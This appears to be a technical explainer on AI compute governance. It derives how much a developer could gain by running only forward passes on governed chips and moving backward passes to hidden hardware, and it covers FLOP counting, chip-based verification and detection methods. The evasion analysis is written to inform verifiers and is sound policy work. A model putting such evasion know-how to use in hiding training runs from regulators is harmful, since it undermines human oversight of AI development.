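# The backward pass's share of training compute and the limits of moving gradient work off governed AI chips

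## Training steps, governed chips and the offloading question

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these weights to make the function useful. Developers train the largest models over weeks or months on thousands of AI accelerators, specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. This computation needs physical chips from a handful of manufacturers, which makes it an attractive target for regulation, and several researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to provide evidence of what they compute. Any such scheme would cover only some processors, so a developer who wanted to hide a training run might try to split the work between covered and uncovered chips. Whether that would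 be worthwhile depends on the structure of a training step.

### One training step

Training repeats the same cycle thousands or millions of times. Each cycle begins with the forward pass, which runs a batch of data through the network using the current weights. In a language model, the data are tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, applies some simpler operations and passes the result to the next layer. The forward pass produces a prediction, such as a probability for every possible next token, and activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer.

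The loss is a single number that measures the prediction's error. For a language model, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Computing it requires the prediction, the correct answer and very little arithmetic.

The backward pass, or backpropagation, then works from the last layer to the first, computing a weight gradient and an input gradient at each layer. The weight gradient measures how small changes to the layer's weights would affect the loss, and computing it requires the activations from the forward pass. The input gradient measures the same for changes to the layer's input. Computing it requires the layer's weights, and the result is passed to the preceding layer to continue the calculation. Because it computes both gradients, the backward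 pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer, the rule for changing the weights, uses the weight gradients to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with two layers of one weight each can show the sequence. The input is 2, the weights are 3 and 0.5, and the correct answer is 1. The first layer computes 3 × 2 = 6, and the second computes 0.5 × 6 = 3. The loss, defined here as half the squared error, is ½(3 − 1)² = 2, and its gradient at the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The backward pass multiplies this gradient by the second layer's input, 6, to get a weight gradient of 12, and by the second layer's weight, 0.5, to get an input gradient of 1. It then multiplies that input gradient by the first layer's input, 2, to get the first layer's weight gradient, 2. An optimizer with a step size of 0.01 changes the weights to 2.98 and 0.38.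 The next forward pass outputs about 2.26 instead of 3, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.80.

The 6 in this example is an activation, and the backward pass needs it to compute the gradient of 12. A processor that takes over the backward pass must therefore either receive the activations or recompute them. The next step's forward pass then needs the new weights. Running the two passes on different machines therefore requires moving data in both directions at every step.

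Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing commercial fine-tuning and inference. For inference, the system records and rechecks only forward passes, because inference involves no backpropagation or weight changes.

### Why rules may depend on telling training from inference

The same accelerators can train a model and serve it to customers, but much of the law and many proposals treat the two activities differently. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it imposes extra duties on the model's provider. To apply such a threshold, a regulator has to know which of a company's computing operations went into training.

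The distinction matters even more for a pause. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which would check that monitored chips only run permitted models, from training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting all effort into inference-only verification, while noting that interest in it is growing and that *AI 2040*, a policy plan from the AI Futures Project, recommends starting there. The interest is understandable, because a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and verification tools would allow them to reopen, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise.

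Offloading threatens inference-only rules most directly. If a rule allows forward passes but not backward passes, a chip that performs only the forward passes of a training run may appear to comply.

The distinction between training and inference may not hold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that developers can now improve capability by using more computation at inference time, and that the two workloads may come to look more alike as their architectures converge. A verifier could then separate training from inference perfectly and still miss some of the activity that matters. This complicates the choice of rule, but it does not make offloading any easier or harder.

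According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the EU's compute rules and the US rules, since revoked, relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. In November the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act for its annual defence bill, but the act would verify where advanced chips are, not what they compute (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Checks on workloads were still proposals. For example, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies publish audited figures for how they divide their compute between research and inference.

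Disclosures like these depend on correct labels. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a company log every job with its type, model and chip-hours. They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that further auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. Such an error could arise, for example, if a company logged a training run's forward passes as inference.

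### How chips would supply the evidence

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the design that later work builds on. Firmware, the low-level software on a chip, would interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the weights in its memory and store a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact weights can reproduce. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector who found a hash could demand the transcript that explains it and test whether the recorded training would have produced those weights. A register that tracks chips from the few factories that make them would stop the developer from understating how many it owns.

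The inspector need not examine every chip. Shavit's formula for the number to sample in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

where p is the desired probability of detection, H the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip performs per day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips the developer owns, f the number of snapshots per chip per day and Tₘ the length of the monitoring period. The term H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could have done the job, so H/aTC is the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part. For an owner of 100,000 H100s and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) would call for about 24,300 samples a year. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would call for 60.

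Offloading would weaken this scheme but not defeat it. If two thirds of a run's FLOP were moved off the governed chips and the run took as long as before, H would fall to a third of its original value, and the inspector would need roughly three times as many samples. But the chips that kept the forward passes would still hold the weights, and snapshots from different days would show them changing. In ordinary service, a model's weights stay the same until its owner replaces the model. Offloading is a bigger threat to checks that look for the operations typical of training.

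*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, describes checks of that second sort. It distinguishes compute accounting, which measures how much work a chip has done, from workload classification, which tries to identify the kind of work. For accounting, a meter on the chip would record clock cycles or a similar quantity, and a security module would sign the reading with a private key that never leaves the device, so that a verifier could confirm which chip it came from. Classification would use signs such as the number of accelerators in use, steady throughput near the maximum and the pattern of traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that an evader could add irrelevant computation to blur the pattern, or spread the work over several data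 centres. Even an authentic signed reading cannot prove that the chip did the whole job.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are, and checking that there are no large undeclared uses, whether on known or hidden clusters. Offloading would involve both a false declaration and an undeclared use, because the governed cluster would run forward passes declared as inference while the rest of the job ran on undeclared hardware. A verifier could catch it by rerunning a sample of the supposed inference and finding that it does not match a permitted model, or by finding the undeclared hardware. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence, including chip security features, network taps, power sensors and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect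 the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

Opinions differ on how long that will take. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, given serious effort. Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms for readiness, is less hopeful about the chips themselves. H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, but these are meant for debugging and are not secured against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the faster route includes adding special-purpose verification devices to data centres, which need not wait for a new generation of accelerators. Ansari considers workload classification usable now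 where operators cooperate, but found no systematic test of it against operators who disguise their work.

### The offloading question

A governed chip is an AI accelerator whose use a verifier can measure or restrict. Every processor outside the verifier's view is ungoverned, whether it is a CPU, a consumer graphics card or an undeclared accelerator. The evader is the party hiding a training run.

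No realistic scheme would govern every chip. Shavit deliberately leaves out consumer devices, because enforcing rules on them would mean policing people's personal computers. Hundreds of thousands of accelerators had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and some chips would need exemptions for work such as climate modelling. The verifier is protected because most of this hardware is poorly suited to large training runs. Shavit notes that an H100 can exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. This protection has weakened somewhat now that start-ups have, according to Ansari, trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

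If the verifier can see only accelerators, does it help an evader to run only the forward passes on them and the backward passes elsewhere?

The evader's real alternative to offloading is to run the whole job on the ungoverned processors. Offloading will nearly always be slower than normal training on the governed chips, but an effective verifier already prevents that. Shavit accepts that unmonitored hardware sets a minimum size of run that any verification system can detect, and the useful question is how far offloading raises that minimum. The gain is the training speed with the split divided by the speed of the ungoverned processors alone. If they would need 100 days alone and 80 with the governed chips' help, the gain is 1.25. At a gain of 1 the governed chips contribute nothing, and below 1 the evader would train faster without them.

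A gain multiplies the speed at which an evader can already train on ungoverned processors, so it matters less when that speed is low. If those processors train at 1% of the governed cluster's speed, a 1.25-fold gain would raise that to 1.25%, which would hardly worry a verifier. The same gain would matter more for an evader with many undeclared accelerators, but those accelerators would already be the larger problem.

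Counting operations gives an upper limit on the gain from offloading. However skilled the evader is, the ungoverned processors must complete their share of the FLOP, and the limit assumes that everything else, including the transfer of activations and weights, takes no time. Timing actual hardware shows how far real systems fall short of the limit, because timings include the transfers and idle periods that a count ignores, but the results apply only to the machines and models tested. The limit can also differ between kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, generating those attempts takes only forward passes and can make up a large part of the work. Published accounts of training runs show how large that part has been in practice, and therefore which limit applies.

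## Why the backward pass costs about twice the forward pass

The split of a training step's operations between the forward and backward passes limits how much offloading can gain. Nearly all of these operations are in matrix multiplications. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass performs two of the same size, one for the input gradient and one for the weight gradient.

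### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights: Y = XW. The input X has one row for each token and one column for each input feature. The weight matrix W has one row for each input feature and one column for each output feature, and the output Y again has one row for each token. Take two tokens, two input features and three output features, with semicolons separating the rows:

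X = [1, 2; 3, 1]  and  W = [2, 1, 3; 1, 2, 1]  give  Y = XW = [4, 5, 5; 7, 5, 10]

The first entry of Y is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Y has six entries and each takes two multiplications, so the forward pass needs 12.

The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, which comes from the layer above. Suppose G = [1, 2, 1; 2, 1, 1]. A superscript T means that a matrix's rows and columns change places, and the two gradients are

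input gradient = GWᵀ = [7, 6; 8, 5]

weight gradient = XᵀG = [7, 5, 4; 4, 5, 3]

The input gradient has four entries that take three multiplications each, and the weight gradient has six entries that take two each. Each gradient takes 12 multiplications, so the backward pass needs 24, compared with 12 for the forward pass.

The counts match because each of the three products needs one multiplication for every combination of a token, an input feature and an output feature. The forward pass multiplies the token's input by the weight. The input gradient multiplies the output's gradient by the weight, and the weight gradient multiplies the token's input by the output's gradient. With T tokens, n input features and m output features, each product takes Tnm multiplications. Each multiplication comes with an addition to a running total, so the usual count is 2Tnm FLOP per product. Some software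 counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. This halves every total but doesn't change the ratio. The simpler operations between layers take only a few FLOP per output, while the matrix multiplications in a large model take thousands.

The two halves of the backward pass can run at different times. The layer below can't start its backward pass until it receives the input gradient, but the weight gradient isn't used until the optimizer updates the weights. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) postponed the weight gradients to fill the idle time that arises when a model's layers are spread over several chips. This raised training speed by up to 23% with similar memory use, and the loss after every step stayed bit-for-bit identical.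 A rule against backward passes on governed chips would therefore have to cover both halves.

Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that computing the full gradient of a function built from basic arithmetic takes at most a small constant multiple of the operations needed to compute the function itself, however many inputs it has. Andreas Griewank later extended the result to computer programs made of differentiable steps. Estimating the gradient by nudging one weight at a time would instead take an extra forward pass for every weight, or 70 billion extra passes for a model with 70 billion weights.

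The theorem gives an upper bound on the compute needed for a gradient, but a verifier would want a lower bound. The theorem does not rule out a method that uses less compute than two forward passes, and the 2:1 ratio describes the standard algorithm. A faster way to multiply matrices would barely change the ratio, because it would speed up all three products.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

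For each token, the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes twice as many, or 4 FLOP per weight. A network with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, or 6N in total, and training it on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.

This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Its N excludes embeddings, the tables that convert each token and its position into a list of numbers, because the trends in the study were cleaner without them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cautions that ignoring embeddings can bias estimates for small models, where they make up more of the total. The GPT-3 report, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also multiplies the forward count by three to include the backward pass. *Performance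 Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses the ratio, taking the backward pass's compute per token as about twice the forward pass's.

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The forward passes take 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the backward passes take 4.2 × 10²⁴. The total, 6.3 × 10²⁴, is a little under two thirds of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, has the same number of parameters and training tokens. A detailed count in *Apertus* (2025) puts its training compute at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% above the rule's estimate.

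Other detailed counts differ more from 6ND. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives totals 12%, 13% and 20% higher than 6ND for the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Much of what the rule omits is attention, the step that combines information from different tokens in a transformer, the standard design for language models.

### The count for a transformer layer

In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) count 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h FLOP for the forward pass of one transformer layer and double that for the backward pass. B is the number of sequences processed together (the microbatch size), s is the number of tokens in each sequence, and h is the number of values that represent each token (the hidden size). They assume that the layer's feed-forward block widens each token's representation from h values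 to 4h and then narrows it back to h.

The table divides the layer into its matrix multiplications. The layer computes three sets of numbers from each token, called queries, keys and values. Comparing queries with keys gives the attention scores, which determine how much of each token's value goes to every other token.

| Step | Forward pass | Input gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 6Bsh² | 6Bsh² | 6Bsh² |
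| Attention scores | 2Bs²h | 4Bs²h | 0 |
| Weighted sum of values | 2Bs²h | 4Bs²h | 0 |
| Output projection | 2Bsh² | 2Bsh² | 2Bsh² |
| Feed-forward block | 16Bsh² | 16Bsh² | 16Bsh² |
| Total | 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h | 24Bsh² + 8Bs²h | 24Bsh² |

The terms with h² follow the rule of 2 FLOP per weight per token, since the layer has 12h² weights and processes Bs tokens. The terms with s² come from attention, which multiplies activations by other activations. The backward pass needs gradients for both sets of activations, and neither is a weight gradient, so all of this compute counts toward input gradients. Qi and colleagues give the same totals for the three columns. Input and weight gradients together take exactly twice the compute of the forward pass at any sequence length.

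GPT-3 has a hidden size of 12,288 and 96 layers, and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. One sequence takes about 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP per layer in the forward pass and 15.3 × 10¹² in the backward pass. Multiplying the forward figure by 96 layers and dividing by 2,048 tokens gives 3.58 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, about 2% more than the 3.5 × 10¹¹ from the 2N rule for 175 billion parameters.

A complete model also has a final layer that scores every entry in its vocabulary. For L transformer layers and a vocabulary of v entries, Korthikanti and colleagues give the cost of one forward and one backward pass as

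72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL)

The coefficient 72 is three times the forward pass's 24. The term s/6h is the extra compute for attention, which comes to 2.8% for GPT-3, and the vocabulary term adds less than half a percent. The formula leaves out any recomputation of activations during the backward pass.

Attention accounts for much more of the compute when sequences are long. By this formula, it takes as much compute as all the layer's weights once a sequence is six times as long as the hidden size. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for generating code, halves the figure for attention because each token in a language model draws only on itself and earlier tokens, which raises the threshold to twelve times the hidden size. That agrees with Kaplan and colleagues, who ignored attention because their models' hidden sizes were far greater than a twelfth of the sequence length.

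In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) adopted the 6ND formula for large dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Developers may use any method accurate to within 30%, which would cover the gaps found for Apertus and Llama 2. But in a footnote the Commission defines "large" by comparing the sequence length with the number of parameters, rather than with the hidden size as Kaplan and colleagues did, so almost any language model qualifies. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 and sequences of 131,072 tokens would easily qualify, although attention would account for about 73% of its FLOP. Because 6ND omits all of that attention compute, a regulator relying on the formula could badly underestimate the training run. The backward pass would still make up two thirds of the run's compute.

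### First layers, small batches and the optimizer

In 2021, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI derived a range of 1:1 to 3:1 for the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute, with 2:1 typical for deep networks trained on large batches. They checked this with a profiler, a tool that counts the operations a network performs.

The low end of the range comes from the first layer. It has no earlier layer to pass an input gradient to, so its backward pass computes only the weight gradient and takes the same amount of compute as its forward pass. One of the test networks had 99.9% of its weights in the first layer, and its ratio approached 1:1 at large batch sizes. This exception matters little for language models, because their embeddings come before the first transformer layer and are normally trained with the rest of the model, so that layer still has to compute an input gradient.

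The high end comes from the optimizer, whose work Hobbhahn and Sevilla count as part of the backward pass. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies each weight's gradient by a step size and adds the result to the weight. This takes 2 FLOP per weight, as much as a forward pass on a single example. For a batch of one, the backward pass therefore takes three times as many FLOP as the forward pass. In a test network with almost no computation in its first layer, the ratio was close to 3:1 at small batch sizes and fell towards 2:1 as the batches grew.

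Larger batches shrink the optimizer's share because it changes the weights only once per batch. If an optimizer needs u FLOP per weight and a batch contains T tokens, the ratio is

(4T + u) / 2T = 2 + u/2T

Adam, a widely used optimizer that keeps running averages of each gradient and its square, needs about 18 FLOP per weight for each update. Most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens in total. At that batch size, counting Adam with the backward pass raises the ratio of backward to forward compute from 2 to 2.00002, and Adam accounts for about one in every 175,000 training FLOP. Moving the optimizer to a different processor doesn't change the number of operations, but it does affect how much data has to move.

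Hobbhahn and Sevilla warn that their profiler miscounted some operations, and suspect this is why several image-recognition networks departed from the expected ratio. The range follows from the equations for backpropagation, so it does not depend on the profiler. Neither the equations nor the profiler gives the time each pass takes, because that also depends on how efficiently a processor handles each operation.

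### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models contain far more weights than they use for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The other experts add no computation for that token in either pass, so the backward pass still takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. N in the 6ND rule therefore has to be the number of active parameters, those that process a given token.

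Using the wrong parameter count can lead to large errors. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times as much, and would wrongly place the model above the AI Act's threshold.

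The optimizer may still have to update all 400 billion weights at every step, but with Adam and a batch of 524,288 tokens, this would add only about 0.02% to the FLOP.

### Frozen weights and LoRA

Fine-tuning offers a more important exception. Developers who adapt an existing model often freeze its original weights and train a small number of new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common method of this kind, each frozen weight matrix W gets an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has N rows and N columns, B has N rows and R columns, and A has R rows and N columns. R, the rank, is much smaller than N. (N and B here describe matrices, not the model's size or the microbatch.)

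Freezing W removes the need for its weight gradient, but the layer must still pass an input gradient down to the adapters below it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, counts the multiply-adds for one token. Full fine-tuning takes N² in the forward pass and 2N² in the backward pass. LoRA takes N² in each pass for W, plus a total of 6NR across both passes for A and B. Its total of 2N² + 6NR is slightly more than two thirds of the 3N² for full fine-tuning.

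For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a LoRA adapter of rank 16, the forward pass takes 16.9 million multiply-adds and the backward pass takes 17.0 million. The ratio is 1.01, so the backward pass accounts for half the FLOP instead of two thirds. A rank of 512 would raise the ratio to 1.2. *DATE-LM* (2025), which compares methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, ignores the adapters' compute and treats LoRA's two passes as requiring equal compute.

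When the weights are frozen, long sequences push the ratio of backward to forward compute back up. Freezing removes the weight-gradient column from the table above but leaves attention's input gradients, which take twice as much compute as attention's forward pass. With a hidden size of 4,096, sequences of 32,768 tokens and the halved attention count, the ratio is about 1.4:1, and it approaches 2:1 as sequences grow longer.

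Using fewer FLOP does not guarantee faster training. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) found that LoRA was sometimes slower than full fine-tuning on an Nvidia A100, and attributed this to small adapter operations that run one after another.

Ko's proposed alternative lowers the ratio further by freezing the lower layers entirely, so the backward pass can stop at the lowest layer being trained. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which has 32 layers, and updated only selected columns of the weight matrices. By the count above, the backward pass would take about three quarters as much compute as the forward pass when the top 24 layers are trained, and about half as much when the top 16 are. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, training the top 24 layers gave an average score of 52.0, the same as training all 32. Training the top 16 gave 47.1, barely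 above the untuned model's 45.9. This is one model and one test, but the result suggests that an evader could not keep cutting the backward pass this way without the model learning less.

Input gradients through frozen weights do not need special hardware either. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, computed them on a phone's neural processing unit, a chip whose software had supported only inference. They wrote new low-level programs that reuse the weights already loaded for the forward pass, and ran the adapters and the optimizer on the phone's CPU. A verifier therefore cannot rule out backward passes on a processor just because it is sold for inference.

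The importance of the lower ratio depends on how well LoRA can replace full training. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if every layer had adapters, but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapters' capacity. Pre-training builds a model's general abilities from trillions of tokens, far more data than the adapters can absorb. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at a rank of 1. Thinking Machines attributes this to the fact that each attempt at a problem supplies only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each would supply 320,000 bits, while rank-1 adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model contain 3 million weights. An evader could therefore use the 1:1 ratio for much fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but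 would still face the 2:1 ratio when pre-training a new model.

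## The most an evader can gain by keeping only forward passes on governed chips

In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. An evader who keeps the forward passes on governed chips and moves the backward passes to ungoverned processors can therefore train at most 1.5 times as fast as with the ungoverned processors alone. Adding more governed chips does not raise this limit. The derivation below is original arithmetic from the operation counts, not a published result.

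### Deriving the limit

Suppose the forward pass for one batch takes 1 unit of compute and the backward pass takes 2. The governed chips can perform G units a day and the ungoverned processors can perform U. On their own, the ungoverned processors use 3 units on each batch, so they complete U/3 batches a day.

Suppose the governed chips take over forward passes, while all backward passes stay on the ungoverned processors because the verifier would catch any on the governed chips. If G is less than U/2, the governed chips are too slow to run all the forward passes, so the ungoverned processors run the rest. Both groups are then fully used and together complete (U + G)/3 batches a day, which is 1 + G/U times the speed of the ungoverned processors alone.

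When G reaches U/2, the governed chips handle every forward pass and the ungoverned processors do nothing but backward passes. At 2 units each, they complete U/2 batches a day. Extra governed chips would have nothing to do, because every batch still has to wait for its backward pass. The gain is therefore

1 + G/U, when G is less than U/2

(U/2) ÷ (U/3) = 1.5, when G is U/2 or more

If U is 6, for example, the ungoverned processors alone complete 2 batches a day. Adding one governed unit raises that to 2.33, and adding three raises it to 3, where it stays even with 300.

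Most of the simplifications in this calculation favour the evader. It ignores data transfers and the time each set of chips would spend waiting for the other's results. Dividing each batch into smaller pieces reduces the waiting but does not remove it.

The limit of 1.5 rests on two assumptions, and an evader could gain more if either is wrong. The first is that the ungoverned processors are not unusually slow at forward passes. If they are slow, moving those passes to governed chips would save more than a third of their time, and only timings on real machines can show how much more. The second is that the verifier catches both halves of the backward pass. If a check caught weight gradients but missed input gradients, the ungoverned processors would have to do only 1 unit of work in 3, and the limit would rise from 1.5 to 3.

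### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any division of the work. Let q be the offloaded share, the fraction of a run's FLOP that must run on ungoverned processors. If the whole run takes C FLOP, those processors need C/U days to do it alone and at least qC/U days to do their share of a split run. The gain therefore cannot exceed

(C/U) ÷ (qC/U) = 1/q

The 1/q limit resembles Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 and under which speeding up one part of a program helps only until the remaining part takes up all the time. When the governed fleet is small, the combined capacity sets a tighter limit, so the maximum gain is the smaller of 1 + G/U and 1/q.

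For full training, q is 2/3 and the limit is 1.5. For LoRA, whose two passes take about the same amount of compute, q is about 1/2 and the limit is 2. Reaching the LoRA limit takes as much governed capacity as ungoverned. The table applies the rule to these two cases and to two other kinds of fine-tuning from the previous section.

| Kind of training | Backward FLOP per forward FLOP | Offloaded share (q) | Highest gain (1/q) |
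|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| LoRA with sequences of 32,768 tokens | 1.4 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| LoRA with short sequences | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Updating a few columns of each weight matrix in the top 24 of 32 layers | 0.75 | 0.43 | 2.3 |

In the last row, the backward pass covers only three quarters of the layers and computes few weight gradients. Training all the weights in those 24 layers would double the ratio to 1.5 and lower the limit to 1.7.

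Recomputing activations on the ungoverned side raises q and so lowers the limit. Reinforcement learning lowers q, because generating rollouts adds forward passes. The rule compares two ways of doing the same run, so it doesn't apply to training methods that replace backward passes with something else.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the governed fleet can perform 100 units of work a day and the evader's ungoverned processors can perform 5. Those processors can complete 5/3, or 1.67, batches a day alone, and 5/2, or 2.5, if the governed chips do the forward passes. The forward passes for 2.5 batches take 2.5 units, so the evader can use only 2.5% of the governed fleet. That fleet would complete 100/3, or 33.3, batches a day if it trained openly, so the split run is 7.5% as fast.

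If the ungoverned processors have only 1% of the governed fleet's capacity, the split raises training speed from 0.33 to 0.5 batches a day. That is 1.5% of the speed the governed fleet could reach by training openly, compared with 1% without the split.

The table extends the calculation to evaders with more hardware, keeping the governed fleet at 100 units.

| Ungoverned capacity | Batches a day alone | Batches a day with the split | Gain | Governed fleet in use | Speed relative to open training on the governed fleet |
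|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 16.7 | 25 | 1.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 200 | 66.7 | 100 | 1.5 | 100% | 300% |
| 400 | 133 | 167 | 1.25 | 100% | 500% |

To use the whole governed fleet for forward passes, the evader needs ungoverned processors with twice the fleet's capacity (U = 2G). Those processors alone could train twice as fast as the governed fleet. As U grows beyond 2G, the relative gain from using the governed chips shrinks because they make up a smaller share of the total compute.

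Imperfect overlap reduces the gain only slightly when the governed fleet is much larger. In the case with 5 ungoverned units, if the two sides took strict turns, each batch would take 0.01 days for the forward pass and 0.4 days for the backward pass, or 2.44 batches a day. The gain would be 1.46 instead of 1.5. Slow transfers could reduce the gain far more, since they would delay every step.

### Comparing the split with a fully hidden run

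An evader who can run backward passes out of view can run forward passes there too. Splitting the passes therefore makes an existing hidden cluster more productive but creates no new way to hide training. Each unit of governed compute that the evader can use adds as much as one unit of ungoverned compute. In the case with 5 ungoverned units, access to the entire governed fleet of 100 adds as much as 2.5 more ungoverned units.

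This split exposes part of the run to inspection, because the ungoverned processors must send the new weights to the governed chips at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 140 gigabytes per step, whereas the text in a batch of 4 million tokens is about 16 megabytes. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study how cloud providers could detect customers who divide or disguise workloads to avoid regulation. They point out that a training run would not normally exchange data with the outside world, so a provider can treat a job as suspicious if it looks like training and exchanges data this way. They also expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals, which gives the provider a pattern to look for.

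Developers have found ways to train over slow connections. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold by having each site perform complete training steps and share its updates only occasionally. Governed chips restricted to forward passes cannot do this because they cannot update the weights on their own. The evader could run them on outdated weights for a while, but would then compute gradients from outdated activations.

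*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that, because of the backward pass, training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An evader can train less, or move the extra energy use to the hidden site by offloading the backward pass, but cannot eliminate it while still updating the weights. The hidden site runs at full capacity with or without the split, so splitting the work changes how long the run takes but leaves the site's power draw about the same.

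A shorter run helps the evader because the hidden cluster has fewer days in which to be discovered, but using governed chips adds a risk of its own. Suppose the hidden site has a constant daily risk h of discovery, and using governed chips adds a daily risk g. If the fully hidden run takes T days, its total risk is roughly hT. At the full gain of 1.5, the split run takes two thirds as long, so its total risk is roughly (h + g) × 2T/3. The split run is safer only if g is less than half of h. A verifier can remove this advantage by making the daily risk from using governed chips at least half that of the hidden site.

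Monitoring of complete training runs suggests that g could be high. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector to the electric current that a GPU draws when idle or running declared inference. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. That rate may not hold for a split run, because a GPU that runs only forward passes should be harder to distinguish from one serving a model. But the detector flags departures from the declared work's pattern, so it could still flag a training run's forward passes if they draw current differently from the declared inference.

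The added risk could be much lower if the verifier relied on the chips' design instead of monitoring their use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes manufacturing chips that are efficient at inference but poor at training, and rates this as moderately feasible within one to four years. If a treaty left such chips unmonitored, an evader could use them for forward passes at little risk. The limit of 1.5 would still hold if the chips were useless for backward passes. However, the same paper warns that developers could probably repurpose some current inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. An evader could use chips like these for the whole training run, so the limit would no longer apply.

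### Idle chips and runs near a limit

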